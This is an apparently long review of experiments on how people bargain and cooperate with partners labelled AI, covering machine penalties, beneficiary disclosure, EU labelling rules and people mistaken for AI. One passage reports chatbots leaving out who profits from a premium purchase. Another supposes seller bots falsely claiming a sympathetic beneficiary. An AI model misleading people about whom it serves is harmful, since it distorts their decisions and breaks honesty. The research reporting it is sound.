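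Von Schenk and colleagues also estimated how much weight people put on the partner's money. In simplified form, a person's utility is

U = (1 − w) · own payoff + w · partner's payoff

and someone with weight w will pay up to w/(1 − w) to give the partner one pound. When people were ahead, w was 0.35 for a human partner, about 0.25 for a machine with a human beneficiary, and close to zero for the other machines. So the average person would pay a little over 50p to give a human a pound, about a third of a pound to give it to someone behind a machine, and nothing if nobody stood to gain.

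If the participants in Osaka were similar, their behaviour makes sense. The average person won't give up a full point to give somebody else one, so proposers should offer little more to an AI whose earnings go to a person. Responders should be happy to help that person when accepting an offer also pays them. The average person's preferences wouldn't explain the extra generosity to human opponents, though, since that also means giving up a full point for each point given. A minority who insist on equal splits may account for some of it, along with a fear that people would reject low offers.

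When people earned less than their partner, they put almost no weight on the partner's money, whether or not it went to a person. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people dislike earning less than a machine as much as earning less than a person. This is some evidence against the idea that people feel no envy when a machine's earnings go to no one. But the estimates were close to zero even for human partners, so this sample showed little envy that a machine partner could have reduced.

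The group that received no information about where the machine's earnings went is the most useful for thinking about labels, because people learn only that their partner is a machine from a bare identity label. When asked afterwards where the money went, 42% of this group answered that nobody received it. Only 18% gave that answer among 150 new people who saw the same instructions but had no decisions to make. Von Schenk and colleagues infer that people believe what lets them keep money with a clear conscience. But players answered after making 30 decisions, so they may instead have been excusing selfish choices they had already made.

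This also complicates the older evidence. Von Schenk and colleagues examined the instructions of 160 experiments with machine players and found that 132 gave no information about the machine's earnings. A machine penalty measured in such an experiment combines participants' reaction to machines with their convenient guess about who, if anyone, gets the money. Only nine of the 160 experiments sent the machine's earnings to a person, as nearly every commercial system ultimately does.

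In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024) had participants play a one-shot ultimatum game against either a human or an algorithm. The algorithm might imitate people, maximise its gains or come with no explanation, and its earnings either did or did not go to a person. People generally treated humans and algorithms alike and didn't distinguish between the types of algorithm. They were more willing to forgo money when a person benefited from the algorithm's earnings. This agrees with the other experiments that the beneficiary matters, but forgoing money could mean offering more or rejecting more, so the result doesn't show whether responders reject more or less often when a person benefits.

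### Are people harder on low offers from an AI?

Responders in the 2003 scanner study accepted more low offers from a computer than from a person, but most later experiments contradict that result. In *For What It's Worth*, Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) gave 480 people an extended ultimatum game in which responders could choose their opponent: a human, a human with an AI adviser, or an autonomous AI that acted for a passive human proposer. Most chose a human, and they demanded more money to reach a deal with the autonomous AI. The researchers also paid responders for accurately predicting what each opponent would do. Most responders who expected to earn more from the human chose the human, but those who expected to earn more from the AI still overwhelmingly avoided it, so distrust of its offers can't fully explain their choice.

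Unlike the two-player games, that experiment also shows that labels let people avoid an AI opponent if they have an alternative. A responder who would reluctantly accept an AI's offer in Osaka might never have bargained with it if she had been free to choose.

In *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, people rejected disadvantageous offers more often when they came from an AI than from a human, and felt worse after receiving them. But they rejected advantageous offers more often when a human made them. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, people behaved as if they felt more envy and less guilt towards the AI. The reduced guilt fits what von Schenk and colleagues found for machines with no beneficiary, but the increased envy doesn't.

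Borthakur and colleagues also measured heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, which psychologists often use as a rough index of self-control. It was more closely related to rejections of unfair offers from an AI than from a human. The team suggests that self-regulation affects how people respond to an AI's conduct more than earlier researchers had assumed. This association can't show that self-control caused the rejections.

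Evidence on norms only partly supports the idea of a harder line. Niszczota and Antoniou asked participants to rate splits in the dictator game from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate), and participants rated a language model's splits lower than a person's. The largest gap was 0.21, for giving away 4 out of 10, which is less than a third of the distance between neighbouring answers on the scale. Even an equal split scored 0.20 lower when a language model made it. Stinginess can't explain that gap, so some people may simply object to a machine making the decision.

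In the ultimatum game, people were more tolerant of rejecting a generous offer when it came from a language model, but this difference was also small (0.12 to 0.17) and did not appear for low offers. People found it no less appropriate for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for that person to reject it herself. This matters for AI delegates that buy or sell, because people will make many bad offers to a delegate that can't credibly refuse them.

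Whether people tolerate less from an AI therefore doesn't depend only on the year of the experiment. They tolerated more in 2003, less in the experiments by Erlei and colleagues and by Borthakur and colleagues, and slightly less in the games with ChatGPT. Ozkes and colleagues found little difference in general, as did Fu and colleagues when they pooled all ten rounds.

The studies may disagree partly because they differ in who loses money when an offer is rejected. In the ChatGPT games and in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, the AI acted for the other player, so someone who resented its offer could take the money away from that player by rejecting it. In the Osaka experiment, the beneficiary had nothing to do with the offer, and people became more lenient. This explanation fits the results, but it was proposed after they were known. A proper test would hold the AI and its offers fixed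 and vary only whether the beneficiary had chosen to use it.

Repetition may matter too. In the last five rounds in Osaka, responders accepted nearly every low offer from GPT-5.4 and were significantly less likely to accept low offers from people. That resembles the 2003 result, but there were so few rejections by then that the size of the estimate means little. People who bargained with GPT-5.4 also reported less anger and disappointment than those who bargained with humans, and fewer said they had punished unfair offers. Some of their early rejections may have been attempts to find out how the AI would respond, and with no beneficiary, these took no money from anyone else.

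So the word "AI" doesn't reliably raise or lower the lowest offer people will accept. The 2003 study and the later rounds in Osaka give some support to the worry that a label makes people easier to exploit because they forgive machines for unfair offers. The other experiments give it little support, and trying to exploit Erlei and colleagues' responders would have been expensive.

### What a label could say about the beneficiary

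People's generosity seems to depend more on knowing who gets the money than on knowing that their partner is a machine. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people shared 5.6 percentage points less with a machine acting as a go-between for another participant than with a human, and a further 9.8 points less when they were not told where the machine's money went. Labeling the partner only as "AI" therefore leaves out the information that made the larger difference. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that naming the beneficiary could offset some of the cooperation lost through disclosure.

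Naming the person who receives an AI's earnings probably wouldn't offset all of the drop in generosity caused by labeling it as an AI. The baseline in the research on beneficiaries was a partner known to be human, and in the ChatGPT games people treated an unknown partner almost as well as a known human. If that holds here, a label naming both the AI and its beneficiary would still leave people less generous than no label.

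Naming the beneficiary also adds less when people already know who it is. Fu and colleagues mention Walmart's use of chatbots to negotiate with suppliers, who presumably understand that Walmart keeps the savings. They also mention a bargaining agent that negotiates for individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. A buyer there might well not know whether a concession helps a private seller, a professional trader or the platform, and finding out could change her offer.

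A chatbot can be openly an AI and still mislead people about who profits. In 2023, von Schenk and colleagues asked two chatbots whether to buy their premium versions. The companion app Replika encouraged the purchase and indicated that it would benefit personally. ChatGPT said it would gain nothing itself but didn't mention that OpenAI would receive the money. Both would have satisfied a rule that only required chatbots to disclose that they are AIs.

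The experiments don't show how people would react to being told the beneficiary's name in ordinary commerce, where the beneficiary would usually be a company. In these studies, the beneficiaries were other participants or, in von Schenk and colleagues' programmer group, a researcher who put the money into the research budget. People may feel less concern for a large retailer than for a fellow participant on modest pay, and they may resent the retailer more when its software makes a low offer. In that case, disclosing the name would inform people without making them more generous.

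Sellers could also use a sympathetic beneficiary as a bargaining tactic. Responders in Osaka accepted nearly every offer of 40 once they knew that a rejection might hurt another participant. To get the same effect, a seller could have its bot tell buyers that it works for a struggling family business, whether or not it does. Disclosing the beneficiary protects the person bargaining with the bot only if the disclosure is true, and even a true disclosure can make that person more willing to accept a poor offer.

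## Three-way bargaining in which some people are labelled AI

A person who dislikes dealing with an AI can often deal with somebody else. Most bargaining games have only two players, so they can't show whether players labelled AI are left out of deals or just get a smaller share. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, tested for both by having groups of three divide 12 points, where any two players could settle the division without the third. They analysed 2,234 participants from 776 groups, all recruited online in the United States. Each player saw the other two labelled "Human" or "AI", but all the players were people.

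### How the game worked

Each group played ten rounds with the same members and labels. Players moved around a triangular grid on which each cell stood for one division of the 12 points. Once two players had stayed on the same cell for ten seconds, that division became final. The third player received her share only if she joined them on that cell. The value of a point fell steadily from 25.5p at the start of a round to zero after two minutes. One randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus, which could reach £3.06.

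Some groups contained only players labelled human, some only players labelled AI, and most a mixture. Nobody knew their own label, so the people labelled AI had no reason to play differently from those labelled human, and any gap in earnings had to start with how the other players treated them. Someone who keeps getting poor offers may later bargain harder or give up, but that is also an effect of the label. In the Osaka experiment, by contrast, GPT-5.4 had its own way of bargaining, which may explain part of the penalty.

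The false labels were fairly convincing. Afterwards, 9.2% of participants said they had doubted that the players labelled AI were AI systems. That figure includes people who had no AI-labelled opponents, so the share could be as high as 12% among those who did. Anyone who disbelieved a label presumably treated that player as a person, which would make the measured penalty slightly too small. But Godazgar and colleagues also excluded 84 people who could not correctly identify their opponents' labels after the game, so the results apply to people who noticed the labels. Many people may overlook a line of text in a chat window.

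The experiment compares players labelled AI with players labelled human. No group played without labels, so the experiment measures the machine penalty but can't directly show what requiring disclosure would change.

### What the label cost

In mixed groups, players labelled AI earned about 18% less per round than players labelled human.

| Mixed groups | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
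| Mean earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Rounds in which the player joined the agreement | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Mean earnings in those rounds | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Average earnings are the chance of joining an agreement multiplied by the average payoff from joining one. Godazgar and colleagues used this to split the gap in two, valuing each difference at the average of the other quantity for the two labels:

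exclusion: (0.882 − 0.835) × 0.935 = £0.044

worse terms: (0.996 − 0.873) × 0.859 = £0.106

So 29% of the gap came from exclusion and 71% from worse terms. (The total is £0.150 instead of £0.154 because this calculation weights every round equally, while the table's first row weights every player equally.) In an earlier experiment with the same bargaining structure, women earned less than men, mostly because the other players left them out of deals, whereas players labelled AI were usually included but were paid less.

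Players' first proposals in a round already gave opponents labelled AI 0.73 points less than those labelled human. The gap was about 0.80 points when a player had one opponent of each kind, and 0.49 points when players with two AI opponents were compared with players with two human ones. Having a human to favour therefore made the penalty larger, but people offered AI opponents less even without one.

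Players labelled AI earned about 12p less per round even in agreements that all three players joined. Unanimity is weak evidence of fairness in this game, because once two players have settled on a cell, the third gets a few points for joining them and none for staying out. The last player to join received 2.6 points fewer than the first. But players labelled AI were no more likely than others to join last, and they still received about half a point less after Godazgar and colleagues accounted for the order of joining.

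The evidence that people drove a harder bargain with the AI was weaker in two-player deals. Players who had one opponent of each kind kept 5.37 points when they settled with the AI and 5.26 when they settled with the human. That difference is not significant on the two-sided test that Godazgar and colleagues report (p = 0.089), though it would be on the one-sided test they had planned (p = 0.044).

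The penalty was larger when most of the group carried a human label.

| Group | Earnings if labelled human | Earnings if labelled AI | Sum for the three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three human labels | £0.805 | – | £2.42 |
| Two human, one AI | £0.882 | £0.659 | £2.42 |
| One human, two AI | £0.873 | £0.756 | £2.39 |
| Three AI labels | – | £0.768 | £2.30 |

The sums in the last column barely differ between the first three rows, so in mixed groups the label moved money between players but hardly reduced the total. A lone player labelled AI earned about 15p less than someone in an all-human group, and each of the two opponents earned about 8p more. For comparison with the 18%, players labelled AI earned 10% less across all the mixed groups than people in all-human groups, and players labelled human earned 9% more. All-AI groups earned slightly less overall, though chance could just about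 explain the difference.

If the pattern holds outside the laboratory, the first people to send AI delegates into a market of humans will lose the most by doing so, and the loss will shrink as others do the same. But Godazgar and colleagues did not plan the comparison between types of group in advance, and ten rounds in a fixed group of three are a poor model of a changing market.

The penalty did not clearly decline over the ten rounds, even though the players labelled AI were people and presumably bargained like people. The best estimate is that it shrank by about 4p between the first round and the last, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 11p to an increase of 4p.

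It isn't clear why people offered less. They may have cared less about an AI's earnings or expected an AI to settle for less. The instructions described the AI as trained on human gameplay, which gave people little reason to expect unusual behaviour, but the experiment did not measure their expectations.

The size of the penalty may not carry over to other settings. The sample came from one country and one recruitment platform, and dropout left about 1,000 of the 3,249 people who joined a group out of the analysis. Godazgar and colleagues do not report whether dropout differed by label. The players also could not talk. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the penalty disappeared when people could chat with an AI that bargained fairly, so the label may have its largest effect in a silent grid game like this one.

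### When the AI acts for a person

Half of the groups read that some players might be autonomous AI agents, and the other half read that some might have delegated their decisions to an AI. Godazgar and colleagues expected a smaller penalty under the second description, because the labelled player would still be a person. The penalty was 16.0p a round in the groups told about autonomous agents and 14.8p in those told about delegation, a difference well within chance.

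A difference that isn't significant may still be real, so they also ran an equivalence test to see whether the data could rule out any difference large enough to matter. They set the threshold at 0.2 standard deviations of players' averages, or 7.1p a round, and the test narrowly failed (p = 0.051). Using the spread of single rounds instead would have raised the threshold to 11.8p, and the test would have passed easily. The near miss matters less than it seems, because 7.1p is almost half of the whole penalty, so even a pass would have left open the possibility that describing the AI as a delegate cuts the penalty by more than a third.

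In Osaka, by contrast, Fu and colleagues found that people were much more willing to accept low offers from an AI when it had a human beneficiary, although they did not offer it more. The two results are compatible, because the three-player game depends heavily on offers and the choice of partner, and a player who is generous in either can lose points. A player in that game who turns down an AI delegate can also make a deal with another person, which nobody in Osaka could do.

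A disclosure duty may therefore reduce the earnings of the person an AI represents. In this game, people who bargained in person with two human opponents earned 80.5p a round, while people labelled AI in the same seat earned 65.9p. An AI delegate would have to win about 22% more than it otherwise would to make up for its label. If people treat unlabelled partners as generously as they did in the ChatGPT games, the duty would cost the AI's user nearly the full 14.6p difference, and much of that money would go to the people bargaining in person.

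The European Union's disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers AI agents as well as chatbots, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The duty binds the company that provides the system, and the Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that people must be informed regardless of who is using it. A person who sends an AI to bargain for them generally can't choose to hide this. Under the guidelines, an autonomous agent should also disclose whom it is acting for, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains in its *EU AI Act update*. The delegation groups were told slightly less, only that another player might have handed over decisions. The fuller disclosure may work better, but it would be unwise to count on that given the present evidence.

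When asked after the game whether they would delegate future negotiations to an AI, participants who had seen AI labels were slightly willing on average, with a mean answer of 4.1 on a six-point scale.

### People wrongly taken for AI

The experiment directly measures how being falsely labelled as AI affects a person. More than a thousand participants carried the label, and those in mixed groups earned less real money because of it. Outside the laboratory, a platform could apply a false label by mistake, but more often there is no label and someone decides that the other person is a machine.

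People often seem to mistake humans for AI when researchers ask them to tell the two apart. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 786 people worked on short tasks by text chat in groups of three, some of which secretly included AI agents. Participants then judged each teammate to be human or AI, or said they weren't sure. They took human teammates for AI in 245 of 887 judgments, or 28%, and were unsure in another 17%. They recognised actual AI teammates only 32% of the time, so their judgment that a teammate was AI was almost no evidence that it was.

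The conversations contained good clues, which a computer classifier used to tell humans from AI very accurately, but people relied on the wrong ones. They were suspicious of teammates who replied quickly, wrote fluently or sounded scripted. People who knew more about AI did no better.

These rates probably overstate everyday suspicion, because asking the question suggests that an AI might be involved. Forced choices exaggerate suspicion further. In Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, judges had to choose which participant was human, so every judge who chose GPT-4.5 also labelled a real person as an AI. One judge, 87% confident, rejected a real person for having "human imitation vibes".

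Hearing a voice offers limited protection against mistaking a person for an AI, since listeners in the study by Li and colleagues also took some real people for machines. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested voices in phone-scam scenarios. Most listeners labelled several of the human recordings as AI, though the study used too few clips to give a reliable rate.

These mistakes may become more common. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) argues that humans are easy to recognise when AI systems are poor, but that people should mistake humans for AI more often as their opinion of the systems improves.

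Outside experiments, the evidence of harm to people mistaken for AI is mostly anecdotal. In a Bloomberg report excerpted in Slashdot's *Call Center Workers Are Tired of Being Mistaken for AI*, a fraud-prevention worker in Texas said callers take her for an AI three or four times a month. She has started interrupting callers who shout, because the AI systems she has dealt with never interrupt. In Landymore's *Angry Callers Accusing Real Customer Support Staff of Being AI*, another worker said callers "just end up yelling at me and hanging up". One forum post collected for *RealityTest* (2026) is from a user of the dating app Bumble whose match took them for a bot and stopped replying.

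Firmer evidence comes from written work. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reports online experiments in which people who suspected a writer of using AI rated the work lower and were less inclined to hire the writer, whether or not the writer had used it. These writers were suspected of getting help from an AI, which is milder than being taken for one.

The worker in Texas can at least tell callers that she is a real person. Players in the three-player game never learned that they were labelled AI and could not have denied it if they had, so the experiment can't show how much of the lost money a denial would have recovered. It also can't show how people who knowingly use an AI delegate would adapt, for instance by having it open with a higher demand or by bargaining in person when the stakes are high.

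## Whether people treat a labelled AI better with experience

In the three-player bargaining game, the gap between players labelled human and players labelled AI held roughly steady over ten rounds. But all the players were people, so their opponents had no better behaviour to discover in those labelled AI. People might gradually treat an AI better if it cooperates more reliably than a person does and the machine penalty comes from expecting too little of it, since they can learn that they were wrong. If they already expect it to cooperate and feel no duty to cooperate in return, they may only learn that they can keep taking advantage of it.

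### Fifty rounds with a learning bot

Much of this debate goes back to an experiment with true and false labels, reported in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019). In December 2017 and January 2018, 698 people in the United States and Canada played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either another participant or a bot. The bot ran a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. Of the 350 people who played with a human, 180 read that their partner was a bot, and of the 348 who played with a bot, 160 read that it was human.

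Averaging over true and false labels, people cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% of the time with humans. Cooperation between two people declined as the game went on, while cooperation with the bot stayed steady. But people cooperated about ten percentage points less when they thought their partner was a bot. They therefore cooperated more with a bot that passed as human than with a real human, and less with an openly labelled bot. This last gap closed only late in the game, when cooperation between people had fallen to the labelled bot's level.

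The penalty showed no sign of fading. In a regression over all the rounds, the effect of the label did not change significantly as the game went on. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but from the second round people cooperated less with a supposed bot whatever it had done so far. The penalty may still have been there from the start, because the first-round estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a penalty of about ten points.

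The results also don't establish that people ignore good conduct. S++ keeps an "aspiration level", the payoff it expects, which starts at the payoff for mutual cooperation. When people defect, this level falls and the algorithm does less to reach mutual cooperation. The level fell further when participants knew they were playing a bot, so over the 50 rounds they faced a less cooperative partner than participants who took it for a human. Their own reluctance to cooperate had helped to make the bot less cooperative, which gave them less reason to change their minds.

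Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues told another 190 people that their partner was a bot, and that the data suggested people did better by treating it as a human. These people behaved much like those who knew about the bot but received no advice. The advice was probably sound, because participants who cooperated more with bots tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58). But it was a weak remedy, since it was only one sentence before a long game and appealed only to self-interest.

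The ten-point difference is between partners known to be bots and partners believed to be human. Nobody played in an opaque condition. The result applies most directly to disclosure rules for bots that would otherwise pass for people. Even for those bots, the researchers do not recommend disguise, because people cannot consent to it in each case without learning that their partner is a bot.

### Choosing between people and bots

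Participants in that experiment were assigned a partner, but Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, let people choose. Their three experiments involved 975 people and used groups of 15, in which ten trustees competed for money from five trustors. In most groups, five of the trustees were bots running OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In each round, a trustor was randomly matched with two trustees and could send both the same question, for example how many points they would return. After reading their replies, she either gave her 10 points to one of them or kept the points. The experimenters tripled any points she gave, and the chosen trustee returned a previously decided number of the 30. At the end of the round, she saw what both trustees had decided, including the one she had not chosen. Trustees were anonymous, so she could learn how bots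 and humans behaved in general but could not track individuals.

The bots were a much better investment than the human trustees. In the first experiment, where nobody was labelled, bots returned 19.1 points on average and humans returned 11.4. Bots also kept their promises more reliably and wrote messages two and a half times as long. A trustor who always picked the trustee with the longer message would have chosen the most profitable one in 76% of rounds. Real trustors did so in 63% of rounds, even in the second half of the game.

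| | Chose a bot | Chose a human | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no labels, nine rounds | 41% | 45% | 14% |
| Second experiment, labels, first two rounds | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Second experiment, labels, last five rounds | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| Third experiment, no labels, last nine of 18 rounds | 50% | 41% | 9% |

When the bots were labelled, trustors avoided them at first and later preferred them. Both differences are only just significant (p = 0.038 and p = 0.045), and each is based on 15 groups, with an effect of a little under 0.6 standard deviations. But the labelled groups in the 18-round experiment showed the same reversal, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

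Low expected returns do not explain why trustors avoided labelled bots early on. In the first two rounds, trustors expected 13.7 points back from a labelled bot and 12.1 from a human, though the difference was not significant. Erlei and colleagues found something similar in their ultimatum game, where responders avoided an autonomous AI even if they expected to earn more from it. In Jiang and colleagues' game, this reluctance faded once trustors could see how much they were losing by it.

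Labels helped because they let trustors credit good conduct to the right group. Jiang and colleagues modelled the trustors' learning with a standard rule, in which a person corrects an expectation by a fraction k of each surprise. In simplified form, after seeing a trustee return R points,

new expectation = old expectation + k · (R − old expectation)

A trustor who can see labels keeps separate expectations for bots and humans, and updates only the relevant one. Without labels, some of what she learns from one group also changes what she expects from the other. Suppose bots always return 19 points, humans always return 11, and she meets both equally often. If she never confuses them, her expectations settle at 19 and 11. If each return also moves her expectation for the other group toward it, but only a third as strongly, they settle at 17 and 13. If she can't tell bots from humans at all,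 both settle at 15, and she has no reason to prefer either.

Trustors in the first experiment were close to that last case. They expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from humans. They underestimated the bots by more than five points and attributed some of the bots' generosity to people. With labels, the gap between the two expectations widened, but trustors still expected too little from the bots.

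Trustors could eventually learn much of this without labels. By the second half of the 18-round experiment, those without labels also chose bots more often than humans. They also became somewhat more inclined to keep their points, especially if they had predicted the returns badly. Labels raised trustors' earnings in the ten-round experiment but made less difference in the longer one, where people without labels had more time to improve.

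This is some of the best evidence for a disclosure duty, partly because the comparison is the right one. In the second and third experiments, everyone knew that some trustees could be bots, so the groups without labels were in an opaque condition. The label made people less likely to deal with the bots at first, and then helped those who did. It protected the people facing the AI, which is a different aim from getting them to treat it as they would treat a human.

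In the labelled groups of the ten-round experiment, trustors chose human trustees less often as the game went on, but these trustees made up the loss by returning fewer points. Over 18 rounds this no longer worked, and human trustees' earnings fell with or without labels. A human trustee who wanted to win trustors back also faced a dilemma, because being generous reduced only his own earnings but mostly improved the reputation of humans in general.

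A label makes bots share a reputation in the same way. This did no harm in these experiments because all the bots ran on one model with minimal instructions. The researchers also found that most other leading models, given the same instructions, returned more than people did. But commercial bots have owners with different aims. If a few firms instructed their bots to promise a lot and return little, people might learn to avoid every bot, or the dishonest bots might profit from trust the others had earned.

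### Expecting cooperation without returning it

Trustors who switched to bots acted in their own interest, so their choice does not show whether people would treat an AI well at their own expense. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) asked participants recruited in the United States what they would do and what they expected their partner to do. In their trust game, the first player could take 30 points for each player or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chose between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player.

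Similar shares of second players expected an AI (83%) and a human (79%) to trust them. When their partner did trust them, 75% shared the gains with a human, but only 34% shared with an AI. They knew their partner's choice before making their own, so mistaken beliefs about that choice cannot explain the gap.

People also cooperated less with the AI in the prisoner's dilemma (36% against 49%) and in chicken (56% against 69%), a game in which defecting earns more only if the partner cooperates. These results are weaker, because Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests and both gaps would narrowly miss significance on two-sided ones. In the stag hunt, where defecting on a cooperative partner costs the defector money too, cooperation was 80% with the AI and 86% with humans, which was not a significant difference. Karpus and colleagues conclude that people exploit an AI for gain and not from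 a wish to beat a machine. That seems right for the main effect, but Dvorak and colleagues found a significant gap of the same six points in a stag hunt with a much larger sample, so some reluctance to cooperate with an AI may remain even when people gain nothing by defecting.

Another of the experiments used a new game in which the second player could take a risk to help the first, with no chance of profit. Of the first players who received this help, 43% repaid a human and 22% repaid an AI. Those who exploited the AI felt less guilty than those who exploited a human. Describing the AI as earning money for an institution did not stop second players from exploiting it in the trust game, but none of the experiments gave the AI's earnings to a particular person.

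*Algorithm exploitation* used one-shot games, so it couldn't test whether people treat an AI better with experience. It does suggest why they might not. Someone who defects even though they expect the AI to cooperate has no new reason to stop when it does cooperate.

An experiment at the Universitat Jaume I in Spain supports this. *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) compared human partners with an artificial agent that played on behalf of a human. In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a person. When the game was repeated, they were less likely to cooperate with the agent, even though a human stood to benefit. They were also more likely to defect on an agent than on a human when they expected their partner to cooperate. People may have feared less retaliation from a program in later rounds,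 or felt less shame about letting it down.

People can also cooperate with AI and humans at similar rates but defect for different reasons. In Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2024), *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, 402 people played prisoner's dilemmas against partners labelled human or AI and given various genders. They cooperated 52% of the time with humans and 49% with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 40.6% of defections against AI came from people who expected it to cooperate, compared with 29.5% of defections against humans. People therefore exploited their partner in about 21% of decisions with AI and 14% with humans, and defected out of distrust in about 30% with AI and 34% with humans. These differences partly cancelled out, so if experience had removed all the distrust, people might still have exploited AI more than the overall rates suggest.

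Exploitation seems to be more common in some places than others. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the American games with 600 people in Japan.

| Share who cooperated | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
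| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

The data support the claim that algorithm exploitation is weaker in Japan, but not the researchers' description of it as absent. The ten-point gap in the Japanese trust game was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real difference of that size or larger. The evidence for a difference between the two countries is stronger (p = 0.008 with both games combined). The machine penalty does occur in Japan, since participants in Osaka offered GPT-5.4 less than they offered humans.

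After exploiting a cooperative AI, Japanese players rated their guilt at 2.5 out of 6, and American players rated theirs at 0.7. The researchers collected these ratings after the game and recruited the two samples through different platforms, so guilt may not be what restrained the Japanese players. Still, the comparison suggests that indifference to machines is not a fixed feature of human psychology.

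### Shared norms and hidden conduct

People may treat machines better if they think others expect it. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues examined this in five online studies with 7,917 people, reported in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (2023). In their game, a helper decided whether to split some money equally with a beneficiary who had none. A punisher could pay to fine a helper who kept it all. A trustor then learned what either the helper or the punisher had done and decided how much money to entrust to that player. Bots could fill any role except the trustor's.

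Helpers shared with a human beneficiary 86% of the time and with a bot 59% of the time. They also risked less by refusing a bot. Punishers fined 48% of helpers who gave a human nothing and 27% of those who gave a bot nothing. Trustors sent 14% of their money to helpers who had refused a human and 27% to those who had refused a bot. Helpers who shared earned similar trust whether they had shared with a human or a bot. So people may treat bots worse partly because others disapprove less when the victim is a machine.

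Trustors who believed people widely agreed that helpers should share showed a larger gap in trust between helpers who shared and those who did not. Trustors also tended to underestimate how much people agreed, so Makovi and colleagues ran two studies in which they told trustors the actual level of agreement. The results were inconsistent.

In one study, trustors from the earlier game returned about a year later and read that 93% of people thought helpers should share. The credit they gave to bots that shared with humans rose from 44 to 55 percentage points, but the credit they gave to humans who shared with bots did not clearly change. In the other study, which randomly assigned people to read a similar message or none, credit instead rose for humans who shared with bots, from 37 to 46 points, and did not clearly change for bots that shared.

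Makovi and colleagues see the two studies together as evidence of a generally positive effect, though they accept that the effect for bot helpers could be zero. The studies have limits that justify more caution. The first had no comparison group to show the effect of a year's delay alone. Both analyses excluded people who didn't believe the message, which in the randomised study could remove people only from the group that received it. People who readily believe that everyone favours sharing may also be more likely to reward it. Neither study tested whether helpers became more generous to bots, which is where the 27-point gap was.

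Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no penalty for the AI label in a public goods game. Three people and a bot each received 100 tokens a round for ten rounds and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among them, so a player who contributed a token lost 0.625 tokens overall and each of the others gained 0.375. The bot was labelled as human in some groups and as AI in others, but everyone saw only the group's total contribution.

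Among 236 participants, those in groups with an AI label contributed 0.4 tokens less than those in groups without one, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. Mutzner and colleagues had not planned the equivalence test in advance. The test also treats participants as independent, although each group included three of them, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater. Even so, the label can't have made a large difference.

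The design explains much of this. The bot contributed everything in some groups, nothing in others, and matched the group's previous average in the rest, and these differences had no detectable effect on people's contributions either. If people could not tell whether the fourth player was contributing everything or nothing, a label telling them what kind of player it was gave them little to act on. They also could not withhold money from the AI alone. When they held back a token, two thirds of the loss to others fell on their human teammates.

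Labels may therefore matter little when an AI is one anonymous contributor among many people. But the penalty could not have appeared in this game, so the result is weak evidence about whether experience would remove it in a one-to-one negotiation. Mutzner and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues, in which people thought all their partners were machines and did show a penalty. Letting players punish each other raised cooperation with the machines but did not eliminate the penalty. Only punishment and rewards together eliminated it.

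### Conditions under which the penalty fades

People can cooperate with a labelled AI as much as with a human when they see it behave well, although some kinds of good behaviour work better than others. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60% to 80% of people proposed, promised and chose cooperation when their partner proposed it and kept its word, whether the partner was a human or an AI. In the chat experiment by Wang and colleagues, only the fair agent matched human partners, even though it sometimes broke its promises and the purely helpful agent always kept them.

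People agreed to cooperate with the fair agent more often than with other humans, but they also broke those agreements more often, so the overall cooperation rates were level. People who faced this agent expected other participants to cooperate with it, while those who faced the helpful agent were divided over whether others would cooperate in return or exploit it. People's expectations of others were the strongest predictor of whether they cooperated themselves. These expectations may have caused people to cooperate, as a shared norm would, but participants reported them after playing, so their own choices could have shaped their answers.

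People's treatment of the AI improved most clearly over time when they could choose their partner, because treating the AI well was then profitable. Trustors could prefer a bot that returned 19 points to a person who returned 11 without caring about the bot or feeling that they owed it anything. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, someone who learns that her partner is forgiving also learns that she will lose less by defecting. This may be why the penalty lasted through 50 rounds with S++ and appeared only in the repeated games in Spain. Shared norms might help where self-interest does not, but attempts to strengthen them by giving people information have had mixed results.

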